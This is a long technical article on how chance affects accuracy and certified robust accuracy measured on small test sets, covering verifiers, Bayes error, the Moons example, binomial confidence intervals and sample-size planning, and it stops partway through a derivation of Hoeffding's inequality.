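# Accuracy and Certified Robust Accuracy on Small Test Sets: Fluctuation, Sample Size and Convergence

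## The scores and the best values they could reach

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as images or emails, into a fixed list of classes. Its developers run it on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of these examples it labels correctly.

Accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, but neural networks often fail on inputs that differ only slightly from these. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter whose answer changes when the sender removes one unimportant word. An altered input that causes such a failure is called an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that can sometimes prove that no adversarial example exists within a chosen distance of a given input. Certified robust accuracy is the share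 of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer at the input and everywhere within that distance.

Both scores are computed on a finite test set, so they depend on which points are in it. On a very small test set, chance can move either score by tens of percentage points, which is enough to put a classifier above the best value any classifier could sustain in the long run. Measuring how much chance affects a score requires exact definitions of the scores and their limits.

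### Four scores for one classifier

A change to an input counts as small if the result stays within a chosen distance of the input, called the radius. All the inputs within that distance form the perturbation set. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measures distance by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, as is usual in work on certification. For an input with two coordinates and a radius of 0.15, the perturbation set is a square with sides of 0.3, centred on the input.

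Robust accuracy is the share of test points for which the classifier gives the point's correct label to every input in the perturbation set. The set contains infinitely many inputs, so researchers can't measure robust accuracy by trying them all. Melis and colleagues note that finding the worst input exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network. In practice, researchers usually compute lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy.

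Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack is an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for an input that the classifier gets wrong, and attack-measured accuracy is the share of test points on which a given attack finds no error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and treats the result as an upper bound because a stronger, undiscovered attack might find errors that the ensemble missed.

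Verifiers provide the lower bound on robust accuracy. At each point, a verifier checks the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. If the margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set, the classifier is correct everywhere in that set. A complete verifier can determine whether this holds for each point, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster because it computes only a lower bound on the margin, and it certifies the point if that bound is above zero. If the bound is below zero, the point might still be robust.

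A toy network with a single input coordinate shows how this happens. Suppose the margin is

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.8,

where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a test point at x = 0.5 and a radius of 0.15. For every x between 0.35 and 0.65 the two ReLU terms differ by exactly 1, so the margin is 0.2 throughout and the point is robust. Now try to prove it with interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each term can take. The first term lies between 1.35 and 1.65 and the second between 0.35 and 0.65. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x, so it has to allow for the first term at its lowest together with the second at its highest. The resulting bound is 1.35 − 0.65 − 0.8 = −0.1. The point is correct and robust, and this verifier does not certify it.

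The same network also has correctly classified points that fail certification because the classifier is not robust there. At x = −0.1 the margin is 0.1, so the classifier is right, but the perturbation set extends down to −0.25, where the margin is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong. Even a perfect verifier therefore could not certify x = −0.1.

Every test point falls into one row of this table:

| What happens at the test point | Accuracy | Attack-measured | Robust | Certified |
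|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the original input | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Right, but the attack finds an error nearby | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Right, with an error nearby that the attack misses | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Right throughout the perturbation set, without a proof | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Right throughout the perturbation set, with a proof | pass | pass | pass | pass |

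Reading across the rows gives the order for a fixed classifier, test set and radius:

certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack-measured accuracy ≤ accuracy.

The last step relies on the convention that the original input belongs to its own perturbation set, so a point that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error that the attack found. Because the order holds for each point, it holds on a test set of any size, but only if all the scores come from the same points. Someone who computes accuracy on one batch and certified accuracy on a different, smaller batch can easily get a certified accuracy that is higher than the accuracy.

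The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be wide. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A computationally intensive verifier certified only 22% of the inputs on its own, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. Running a faster, looser verifier first, and then the intensive one on the remaining inputs, raised the certified share to 36% for the same network. The upper bound for these inputs was 48%, so the network's robust accuracy on them is between 36% and 48%.

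*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, has a more extreme pair, also on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1. One network, trained on adversarial examples, had an attack-measured accuracy of 98.95% and a certified accuracy of almost zero. Another, trained with certification in mind, had an attack-measured accuracy of 98.58% and a certified accuracy of 98.52%. Robust accuracy lies between the two scores, so it is known to within 0.06 percentage points for the second network but could be almost anywhere on the scale for the first. A low certified score can therefore mean that the network is fragile or only that the verifier failed to prove its robustness.

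### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Some mistakes come from ambiguity in the data. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could also be the back of a dog. If both animals sometimes produce that same image, any label always given to it will sometimes be wrong.

The Bayes error measures how much of this there is. Write p(k|x) for the probability that an input x has the label k. The best anyone can do at x is to answer with the most probable label, and that answer is wrong with probability 1 − max_k p(k|x). The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over the distribution of inputs:

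Bayes error = E[1 − max_k p(k|x)].

It is the lowest error that any classifier can have on the distribution, and one minus the Bayes error is the best achievable accuracy.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from two equally common classes, with class 0 spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class 1 spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8. The classes overlap between 0.8 and 1, where each label has probability one half, so even the best classifier is wrong half the time there. Outside the overlap, the label is certain. A fifth of all inputs fall in the overlap, so the Bayes error is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% and the best achievable accuracy is 90%.

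The best achievable robust accuracy is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have on a distribution at a given radius, and it is usually lower than the best achievable accuracy. With the same two classes and a radius of 0.15, a classifier that switches its answer from 0 to 1 at 0.9 cannot be robust for inputs within 0.15 of the switch. It is right throughout the perturbation set for class 0 inputs below 0.75 and class 1 inputs above 1.05, which make up 75% of each class. No classifier does better by putting the switch elsewhere or switching more than once, so neither robust accuracy nor certified robust accuracy can exceed 75%. Exact limits are also known for some less artificial distributions, including the pairs of Gaussian classes that *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses.

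### Test score, population score, best achievable score

A classifier's accuracy, as reported in a paper, could refer to either of two quantities, and readers often compare it with a third. Confusing these quantities causes much of the trouble with small test sets.

The test score is the fraction of test points that pass, meaning that they are classified correctly (for accuracy) or certified (for certified robust accuracy). It is the only one of the three scores that can be observed directly. The population score is the probability that a new point from the same distribution passes with the same fixed classifier. If the test points are independent draws from that distribution, the test score approaches the population score as their number grows. The best achievable score is the highest population score that any classifier could have, so it depends on the distribution (and, for robustness,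 the radius) but not on the network being tested.

A classifier's population score can never exceed the best achievable score, but its score on a test set can. For example, a classifier can score 100% on five test points that happen to be easy, whatever the Bayes error.

Even careful work can confuse a test score with a population score. In an appendix, Zhang and Sun define accuracy and certified robust accuracy by formulas that average over a finite test set, which makes them test scores, but then explain each one as a probability for an input from the distribution, which is a population score. The difference between the two hardly matters with an enormous test set, but it can be large with only five points.

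### The Moons classifier

All three quantities can be calculated for a distribution with a known formula, so the Moons experiment of Zhang and Sun makes a good running example. Moons is an artificial data set with two classes and two coordinates per input. The first class follows the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The second follows the lower half of an equal circle centred on the point (1, 0.5), so the two arcs interlock. Each input is a point chosen uniformly at random on its class's arc, with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation added to both coordinates.

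Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a point at any location could have come from either moon, and the Bayes error cannot be zero. Zhang and Sun put it at 8.54%, which makes the best achievable accuracy 91.46%. They do not report the standard deviation of the noise, so nobody can reproduce the exact distribution from the paper's text. No formula exists for the distribution of the paper's photographic data, so they had to estimate it before calculating any limit.

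They trained a small network of three layers on Moons twice. The first time they used standard training, which fits the network to the labels of the training points. The second time they used certified training, which also penalises the network for the worst error that a verifier cannot exclude near each training point. For certification they used the L-infinity norm with a radius of 0.15, hence the square with sides of 0.3. These are the results:

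| | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.23% | 80.06% |
| Certified training | 89.66% | 84.24% |
| Calculated limit | 91.46% | 85.72% |

Certified training lowered accuracy by 1.57 percentage points and raised certified accuracy by 4.18 points. Zhang and Sun report a 5.1% improvement, which is roughly the gain relative to the starting value. In the bottom row, the 91.46% limit follows directly from the definition of the Bayes error. The 85.72% limit comes from a longer calculation on a smoothed version of the distribution, and it may not bound every classifier.

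Zhang and Sun knew that scores like these depend on the size of the test set. With only five samples, they write, "there is a high chance we get a very high or very low accuracy." They therefore enlarged the test set gradually and reported the value to which the score converged. This is easy with Moons, where new test points take almost no effort to generate.

Zhang and Sun also plotted the test score against the logarithm of the sample size, in one panel for accuracy and another for certified robust accuracy. Each panel includes two reference values. One is the population score, which they obtained by integrating the network's predictions over the whole distribution. The other is the limit, which is one minus the Bayes error for accuracy and the calculated upper bound for certified robust accuracy. They report that in both panels the test score converges to a value below the limit as the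 sample grows.

Reading a sample size off the plot is harder, because the axis label leaves out the base of the logarithm. The mark at 12.5 in the accuracy panel would mean about 268,000 test points with natural logarithms and about 5,800 with base 2. Base 10 would give an implausible three trillion. The two plausible answers for how many points the score needed to settle differ by a factor of 46.

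Zhang and Sun do not give a stopping rule for deciding that a score has converged, a confidence interval around the converged values, or the size of the test sets. The accuracy after standard training is 0.23 percentage points below its limit, and the certified accuracy after certified training is 1.48 points below the calculated bound. The size of the chance error in the test scores relative to these gaps depends on the number of test points.

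## Why five test points can give almost any score

Each test point either passes or fails, so a test set of five points allows only six scores: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The Moons network has an accuracy of 91.23% after standard training. The nearest possible score, 100%, is 8.77 percentage points too high, and the next nearest, 80%, is 11.23 points too low. Any five-point score for this network is therefore wrong, and which score it gets depends on which five points happen to be drawn.

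### How often each score comes up

Let p be the population score and n the number of test points. The calculation assumes that the developers fix the classifier before they draw the test points, and that they draw every point independently from the same distribution. Each point then passes with probability p, regardless of the results at the other points. Before the draw, this probability is the same for every point because p averages over both easy points, such as those at the top of the upper moon, and much harder ones between the two arcs.

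Take one particular order of results with s passes and n − s failures. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so this order has probability p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The same number of passes can occur in n!/(s!(n − s)!) different orders, which gives

P(s passes) = n!/(s!(n − s)!) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s).

This is the binomial distribution. *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II* (Martin and Hirschberg, 1996) applies it to the number of test errors, which is the same calculation with passes and failures swapped. It works for both accuracy and certified robust accuracy because it describes the number of passes, whatever counts as a pass.

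If p = 0.9123, the probability that the first four points pass and the fifth fails is 0.9123^4 × 0.0877, or 6.08%. The single failure is equally likely to be at any of the five points, so the probability of exactly four passes is five times as large, 30.4%. The table below gives the probability of every outcome, using two converged values from Zhang and Sun as the population scores. One is the 91.23% accuracy of a network after standard training, and the other is the 84.24% certified accuracy of a different network after certified training.

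| Passes out of 5 | Test score | Probability if p = 91.23% (accuracy) | Probability if p = 84.24% (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 30.4% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

Nearly two thirds of five-point tests would give the first network a perfect score, which is above the best achievable accuracy of 91.46%. About one test in sixteen would give it 60% or less. The certified score varies more, with 42% of tests putting it at 100% and 18% putting it at 60% or below. The mean score over a great many five-point tests equals p, but this is little help to a developer who runs one test.

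A test on five points can also miss real differences between networks. Certified training raised the certified accuracy on Moons from 80.06% to 84.24%. If a developer certifies each of these two networks on its own set of five points, the better network scores higher only 40% of the time. The two tie 33% of the time, and the worse network scores higher the remaining 27%.

Using the same points for both scores doesn't solve the problem. The network with certified training has an accuracy of 89.66% and a certified accuracy of 84.24%, so it classifies 5.42% of points correctly without a proof of robustness. 76% of five-point sets contain no such point, so they give identical scores.

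### The standard error

Listing every outcome is impractical for large test sets, and a single number usually does the job. Give each test point the value 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The average value is p. A pass lies 1 − p above this average and a failure lies p below it, so the average squared distance, or variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of passes among n points has variance np(1 − p). The test score is this number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the test score is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

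standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many test points. As the test set grows, the typical deviation of the number of passes from its expected value also grows, but more slowly. At p = 91.23%, this deviation is 2.8 passes with 100 points and 5.7 passes with 400. As a share of the test set, it falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.4.

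| Test points | Effect of one point on the score | Standard error if p = 91.23% | Standard error if p = 84.24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12.65 | 16.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.94 | 11.52 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.32 | 8.15 |
| 50 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.83 | 3.64 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

(All values except the number of test points are in percentage points.)

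The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. This is why the certified score of 84.24% fluctuates about 29% more than the accuracy of 91.23% on test sets of the same size. Even with 10,000 test points, the standard error of the accuracy is larger than the 0.23 percentage point gap between the accuracy and the best achievable accuracy.

For large test sets, about 68% of scores fall within one standard error of p and about 95% within two. This pattern does not hold for five points. At p = 91.23%, scores of 80% and 100% are within one standard error, but the next possible score, 60%, is more than two away. The ranges of one and two standard errors around p therefore contain the same 93.6% of scores.

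Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, describes a Kaggle contest to predict from brain scans whether a person had schizophrenia. The organisers scored each entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28, and an entry's two accuracies differed by about 15 points in either direction. If the population score were 75%, the binomial model would put 90% of such differences within about 19 points, so chance alone could explain them. But the contest is weaker evidence than its number of entries suggests, because all the entries shared the same two test sets.

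### What the law of large numbers promises

The test score's approach to the population score follows from the law of large numbers. In its basic form, the law states that for any tolerance ε above zero, however small,

P(|test score − p| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

This follows from the standard error by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean. Here, the probability that the score differs from p by ε or more is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²). For an accuracy of 91.23% and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 3.2% with 1,000 test points. This limit is crude, as the true probability under the binomial distribution is below one in a million. With five test points, Chebyshev's formula gives 640%, which rules out nothing. The true probability is 100%, since none of the six possible scores is within 5 points of 91.23%.

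The law of large numbers guarantees nothing about any particular finite test set, and the score need not get closer to p with every new point. If the first five points all pass, the sixth still passes with probability p, so later points don't compensate for the early luck. The score drifts down from 100% toward p because hundreds of later points eventually outweigh the first five.

### Four ways to compute an interval

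A developer who has only a test score doesn't know p and so can't look up the standard error in the table. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the test results by a method designed so that 95% of test sets would produce a range containing p. The share of test sets that actually do is the method's coverage. The methods below assume that the developer fixed n in advance. A developer who recalculates the interval after every new batch and stops when it looks good needs a different method.

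**The normal approximation.** The usual textbook interval puts the test score, written p̂, in place of p in the standard error:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

If all five points pass, p̂ = 1 and the standard error is zero, so the normal interval is 100% ± 0. If four pass, it runs from 44.9% to 115.1%. With five test points, every normal interval either has zero width or extends beyond the possible range of 0 to 100%.

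Martin and Hirschberg list several rules of thumb for when the approximation is good enough. One requires at least five expected passes and five expected failures, and a stricter one requires np(1 − p) to be at least 10. At an accuracy of 91.23%, the first rule requires 58 test points and the second 125. With five points, np(1 − p) is 0.4. Martin and Hirschberg point out that the number of errors matters more than the size of the test set, so a better classifier needs a larger test set for the approximation to be acceptable.

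**The Wilson interval.** The trouble with the normal interval is that it estimates the chance error from p̂, which may itself be badly off. Wilson's method instead tries every candidate value of p and uses the standard error that the candidate would imply. It keeps each candidate for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose again that all five points pass. A candidate of 70% has a standard error of 20.5 points, and the observed 100% is 1.46 standard errors away, so 70% stays in. A candidate of 50% has a standard error of 22.4 points, and 100% is 2.24 standard errors away, so 50% drops out. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic equation gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

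[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

When every point passes, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For five points this is 5/8.84, or 56.6%, and the upper end is 100%.

**The Clopper-Pearson interval.** This method uses the binomial distribution directly. The lower end is the value of p at which s or more passes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which s or fewer passes would have that probability:

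Σ (k from s to n) n!/(k!(n − k)!) × p_low^k × (1 − p_low)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to s) n!/(k!(n − k)!) × p_high^k × (1 − p_high)^(n − k) = 0.025.

If no point passes, the lower end is 0, and if every point passes, the upper end is 100%. For five passes out of five, the first equation reduces to p_low^5 = 0.025, so the lower end is 47.8%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every p and n, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

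**The Jeffreys interval.** This one comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown p as having a probability distribution of its own. Before the test, the Jeffreys prior gives each p a weight proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the probability of the observed results, p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), gives

p^(s − 1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − s − 1/2),

which, after scaling so that the total probability is 1, is a Beta distribution with parameters s + ½ and n − s + ½. The interval cuts off 2.5% of this distribution at each end. Martin and Hirschberg recommend the Jeffreys prior when nothing else is known about the problem. Strictly speaking the result is a credible interval: given the prior, p lies inside it with a probability of 95%. Its coverage over repeated test sets is a separate matter, which can be checked in the same way as for the other methods.

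The table applies the four methods to the two most likely outcomes of a five-point test. The last two columns give the exact coverage for the two Moons scores, which is the total probability of the outcomes whose interval contains p.

| Method | 5 of 5 pass | 4 of 5 pass | Coverage if p = 91.23% | Coverage if p = 84.24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 44.9% to 115.1% | 36.2% | 54.5% |
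| Wilson | 56.6% to 100% | 37.6% to 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 47.8% to 100% | 28.4% to 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Jeffreys | 62.1% to 99.99% | 37.1% to 97.7% | 93.6% | 97.0% |

For an accuracy of 91.23%, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contains that value only slightly more than a third of the time. It misses whenever all five points are classified correctly, which is the most common outcome.

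None of the methods has a coverage of exactly 95%, and with five points none could, because there are only six possible outcomes and coverage changes in jumps. When p is 91.23%, an interval method that covers p after four or five passes has a coverage of 93.6%. If it also covers p after three passes, its coverage rises to 99.4%, with nothing in between.

The better intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately but are not very informative. After a perfect score on five points, Wilson's method gives a range of 57% to 100% for the population score, so the classifier could be poor or excellent. Narrowing that range requires more test points rather than a better formula.

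### Why the bootstrap fails on a perfect score

The bootstrap is a popular alternative because it needs no formula for the distribution of the score. A computer draws n points at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some points appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score on this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the middle 95% of these scores as the interval.

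If four of five test points pass, a resample can contain anything from zero to five passes, and the percentile interval runs from 40% to 100%, which is reasonable. But if all five pass, every resample contains only passes and scores 100%, so the interval has zero width, and drawing more resamples doesn't change this.

The bootstrap treats the test set as if it were the whole distribution. If all five test points pass, resampling them can't produce a failure, even though 9% of points in the distribution fail. At p = 91.23% and n = 5, the percentile bootstrap covers p in exactly the same cases as the normal approximation, so its coverage is also 36.2%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid this problem by including values of p that could plausibly have produced five passes. A classifier with a population score of 60% would pass all five points 7.8% of the time, so both intervals include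 60%.

### How the intervals perform in experiments

Developers can't choose a default method from an exact calculation for one classifier. Three research groups have tested the methods across a wide range of population scores and found broadly the same result.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), studied small tests of large language models in which each answer is either right or wrong. They drew 100 true scores uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, as did Bayesian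 intervals that used a flat prior instead of the Jeffreys prior. After five passes out of five, the flat-prior interval runs from 54.1% to 99.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a test size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that size depends on the situation. They argue that developers have no reason to look for one, since the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large test sets.

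High scores are harder for the normal approximation than an even spread of scores suggests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to choose the default methods for a statistics package, evalstats. The pass/fail part used twelve population scores between 2% and 98%. Seven of them were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal approximation is weakest. Each combination of score and test size had 2,000 simulated test sets. These are the average coverages:

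| Test points | Normal | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

At their worst combination of population score and test size, the normal and bootstrap intervals both had a coverage of 16.6%. The minimum was 89.0% for Jeffreys, 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson. Perfect scores probably explain the low coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals. A classifier with a population score of 98% passes all 15 points of a 15-point test 74% of the time, and each time both methods give an interval of zero width.

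Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results for language models, treating the average over the full benchmark as the true score. The normal intervals did better there, covering the true score 84.9% of the time at 15 points and 94.9% at 100, while Wilson's coverage stayed near 96% throughout. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 points. Arawjo narrowly preferred Wilson to Jeffreys, for consistency with the package's other, non-Bayesian methods.

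In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) ran a third test, using the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 classification tasks, such as diagnosing skin lesions. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it at each of several sizes, starting at 10 images. With 10 images, the median coverage of the Wilson interval for accuracy was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for a more elaborate version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap. Even the intervals with good coverage were about 50 percentage points wide at that size. From about 25 images upwards, the difference between Wilson and the bootstrap was too small to matter in practice.

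Bootstrap coverage was 91% with 10 images, but only 69% with 15 points in Arawjo's study. Different population scores probably explain most of the gap. A model that is right 75% of the time gets a perfect score on 10 images only 5.6% of the time, so the bootstrap interval rarely collapses to a single point. A classifier as accurate as the Moons network gets a perfect score on 10 points 40% of the time. The medians that André and colleagues report also don't show the worst cases. With 50 images, every severe failure of the percentile bootstrap for accuracy occurred on a data set with very unequal class sizes. The bootstrap's good median coverage in medical imaging is therefore little reassurance for developers who expect a high score, and the Wilson interval is the safer default in all three studies.

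### What the intervals leave out

All these intervals measure one source of error, the random choice of test points for a fixed classifier. Other sources can be larger.

If Zhang and Sun had trained the same Moons network again from different random starting weights, the new network would probably have had a slightly different population score. Testing the first network on more points can't show how large that difference is. André and colleagues treat evaluating one trained model and evaluating a training method as separate problems. A hospital that wants to use a particular model needs to know how well that model performs, while a researcher who claims that a training method is better needs to know how much the results vary with the training data, the random seed and the settings.

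Cross-validation experiments show the effect of retraining. In cross-validation, researchers train several classifiers on different parts of their data and test each one on the part left out. Martin and Hirschberg simulated data sets of 100 points until they had 1,000 whose classifiers all had nearly the same true error, about 2.03%. The number of cross-validation errors fitted the binomial distribution well, but they note that this result doesn't extend to classifiers whose true errors differ. Varoquaux looked at real brain-imaging data, where the true errors do differ and the samples are often related. For 100 independent samples and a population score of 75%, the binomial distribution puts 90% of scores within about 7 percentage points of the truth. In cross-validation on the real data, the corresponding range extended at least 10 percentage points in each direction.

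Choosing a classifier by its test score biases that score upward, and an interval computed from the winner's score alone does not correct for this. Suppose a developer trains ten networks that all have a certified accuracy of 80%, and tests each on its own five points. There is a 98% chance that at least one scores 100%. Reporting only that network, with its Wilson interval, would make it look better than the other nine, although all ten have the same certified accuracy.

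The intervals also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test points. In *Beyond Anatomy*, Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) examine five neural networks that together predicted autism from brain scans with 95% accuracy on 60 test subjects. Each subject accounts for 1.67 points of that score. If the score represents 57 correct answers on 60 independent subjects, the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. However, the test subjects came from the same scanning sites as the training subjects. Madani and colleagues note that studies using the same collection of scans have often reported accuracies of only 60 to 70% when they tested on other sites or data sets. Those studies used other models, so their results don't measure how far this one's accuracy would fall, but they are a reason not to treat 86.3% as a lower limit for a new hospital. On Moons, changing the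 amount of noise would have a similar effect, because it would change the population score itself.

Dependence between test points makes the intervals too narrow even when the distribution stays the same. Ten images of one patient tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than images of ten different patients. If the points come in groups of m and the results of any two points in a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the test score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 100 images, ten from each of ten patients, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the score is about as precise as one from 27 independent images. At a population score of 91.23%, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

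A standard correction estimates the dependence from the test results and enlarges the standard error accordingly. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated exams with grouped questions, such as several about one passage. On small test sets, the corrected normal intervals still contained the true score too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own pass rate produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every test size.

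## How many test points to plan for

After a test, a developer can use a confidence interval to see how precise the result was. Before collecting any points, the developer can choose the desired precision and use the same calculation to find the number of points needed.

The precision needed depends on the decision. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used networks trained on adversarial examples as "teachers" for "student" networks trained for certification. Teachers are very slow to verify, so De Palma compared the two on only the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The student's certified accuracy was 64.4% and the teacher's was 1.2%. With 500 images, the student's 95% interval extends about 4 percentage points each way, which hardly matters when the gap is 63 points. But 500 images would be too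 few to reliably rank the student against a network whose certified accuracy was one point higher.

### From a margin to a number of points

The developer first works out what the score is for, because that determines the margin m, the largest chance error that the decision can tolerate. Next comes the confidence level, usually 95%, and then a guess at the population score p, from a pilot test or a similar classifier. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.96 standard errors:

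m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

| Guessed score | Margin of 10 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 2,401 | 9,604 | 38,416 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 | 24,586 |
| 84.24% (Moons, certified) | 51 | 204 | 1,275 | 5,100 | 20,401 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 864 | 3,457 | 13,830 |
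| 91.23% (Moons, accuracy) | 31 | 123 | 768 | 3,074 | 12,294 |
| 99% | 4 | 15 | 95 | 380 | 1,521 |

A margin as small as 0.23 percentage points, the gap between the Moons accuracy and its limit, requires about 58,000 test points. Raising the confidence level to 99% replaces 1.96 with 2.576 and multiplies every entry by 1.73.

A wrong guess at the score usually changes the margin only modestly. If a developer plans for 90% and the population score turns out to be 80%, the 3,457 test points give a margin of 1.33 percentage points instead of 1. The cautious choice is to plan for the plausible score closest to 50%, because it has the largest p(1 − p).

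The formula relies on the normal approximation, which fails in the table's lower left corner. The formula gives a margin of 5 percentage points for 15 test points at a score of 99%, but 86% of such tests would have a perfect score, and the Wilson interval for a perfect score on 15 test points extends down to 79.6%. The formula's sample sizes meet Martin and Hirschberg's stricter rule of thumb, that np(1 − p) should be at least 10, when the margin is below about 0.62 × p(1 − p). This allows margins up to 5.6 percentage points at a score of 90%, but only up to 0.6 at 99%.

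Within those limits, the formula agrees well with tests on real model outputs. André and colleagues found that medical classification tasks typically needed about 250 images for an interval 10 points wide (a margin of ±5 points). The formula gives 246 at a score of 80%. Segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour, needed about 50 images for the same width. Each segmented image gets a graded score, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

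### Planning for a threshold

Even with a small enough margin, a test may not show whether a network meets a required accuracy. Suppose a developer will use a network only if the interval for its certified accuracy lies entirely above 80%, and guesses that the population score is 84.24%. The formula gives 284 test points for a margin of 4.24 percentage points, which just reaches 80%. But the test score will fall below 84.24% about half the time, and then the interval will usually include 80%. With 284 test points, the Wilson interval lies entirely above 80% in only 42% of test sets.

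The probability that a test detects a difference that really exists is its power. For the Wilson interval to clear a threshold t, the test score must exceed t by 1.96 standard errors, computed at t. For a power of 80%, the population score must be a further 0.84 of its own standard errors above that, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. This gives

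n = [1.96 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]²/(p − t)²,

or about 660 points in this example. That is more than twice the number that the margin alone suggested.

### A size that needs no guess

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is valid for every p and doesn't use the normal approximation. Write X₁ to Xₙ for the results, each 1 or 0. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(test score − p ≥ m) ≤ e^(−λnm) × E[e^(λ(X₁ − p) + … + λ(Xₙ − p))].

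The points are independent, so the expectation is a product of n equal factors. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) for any quantity confined to an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnm), which is smallest at λ = 4m, where it equals e^(−2nm²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

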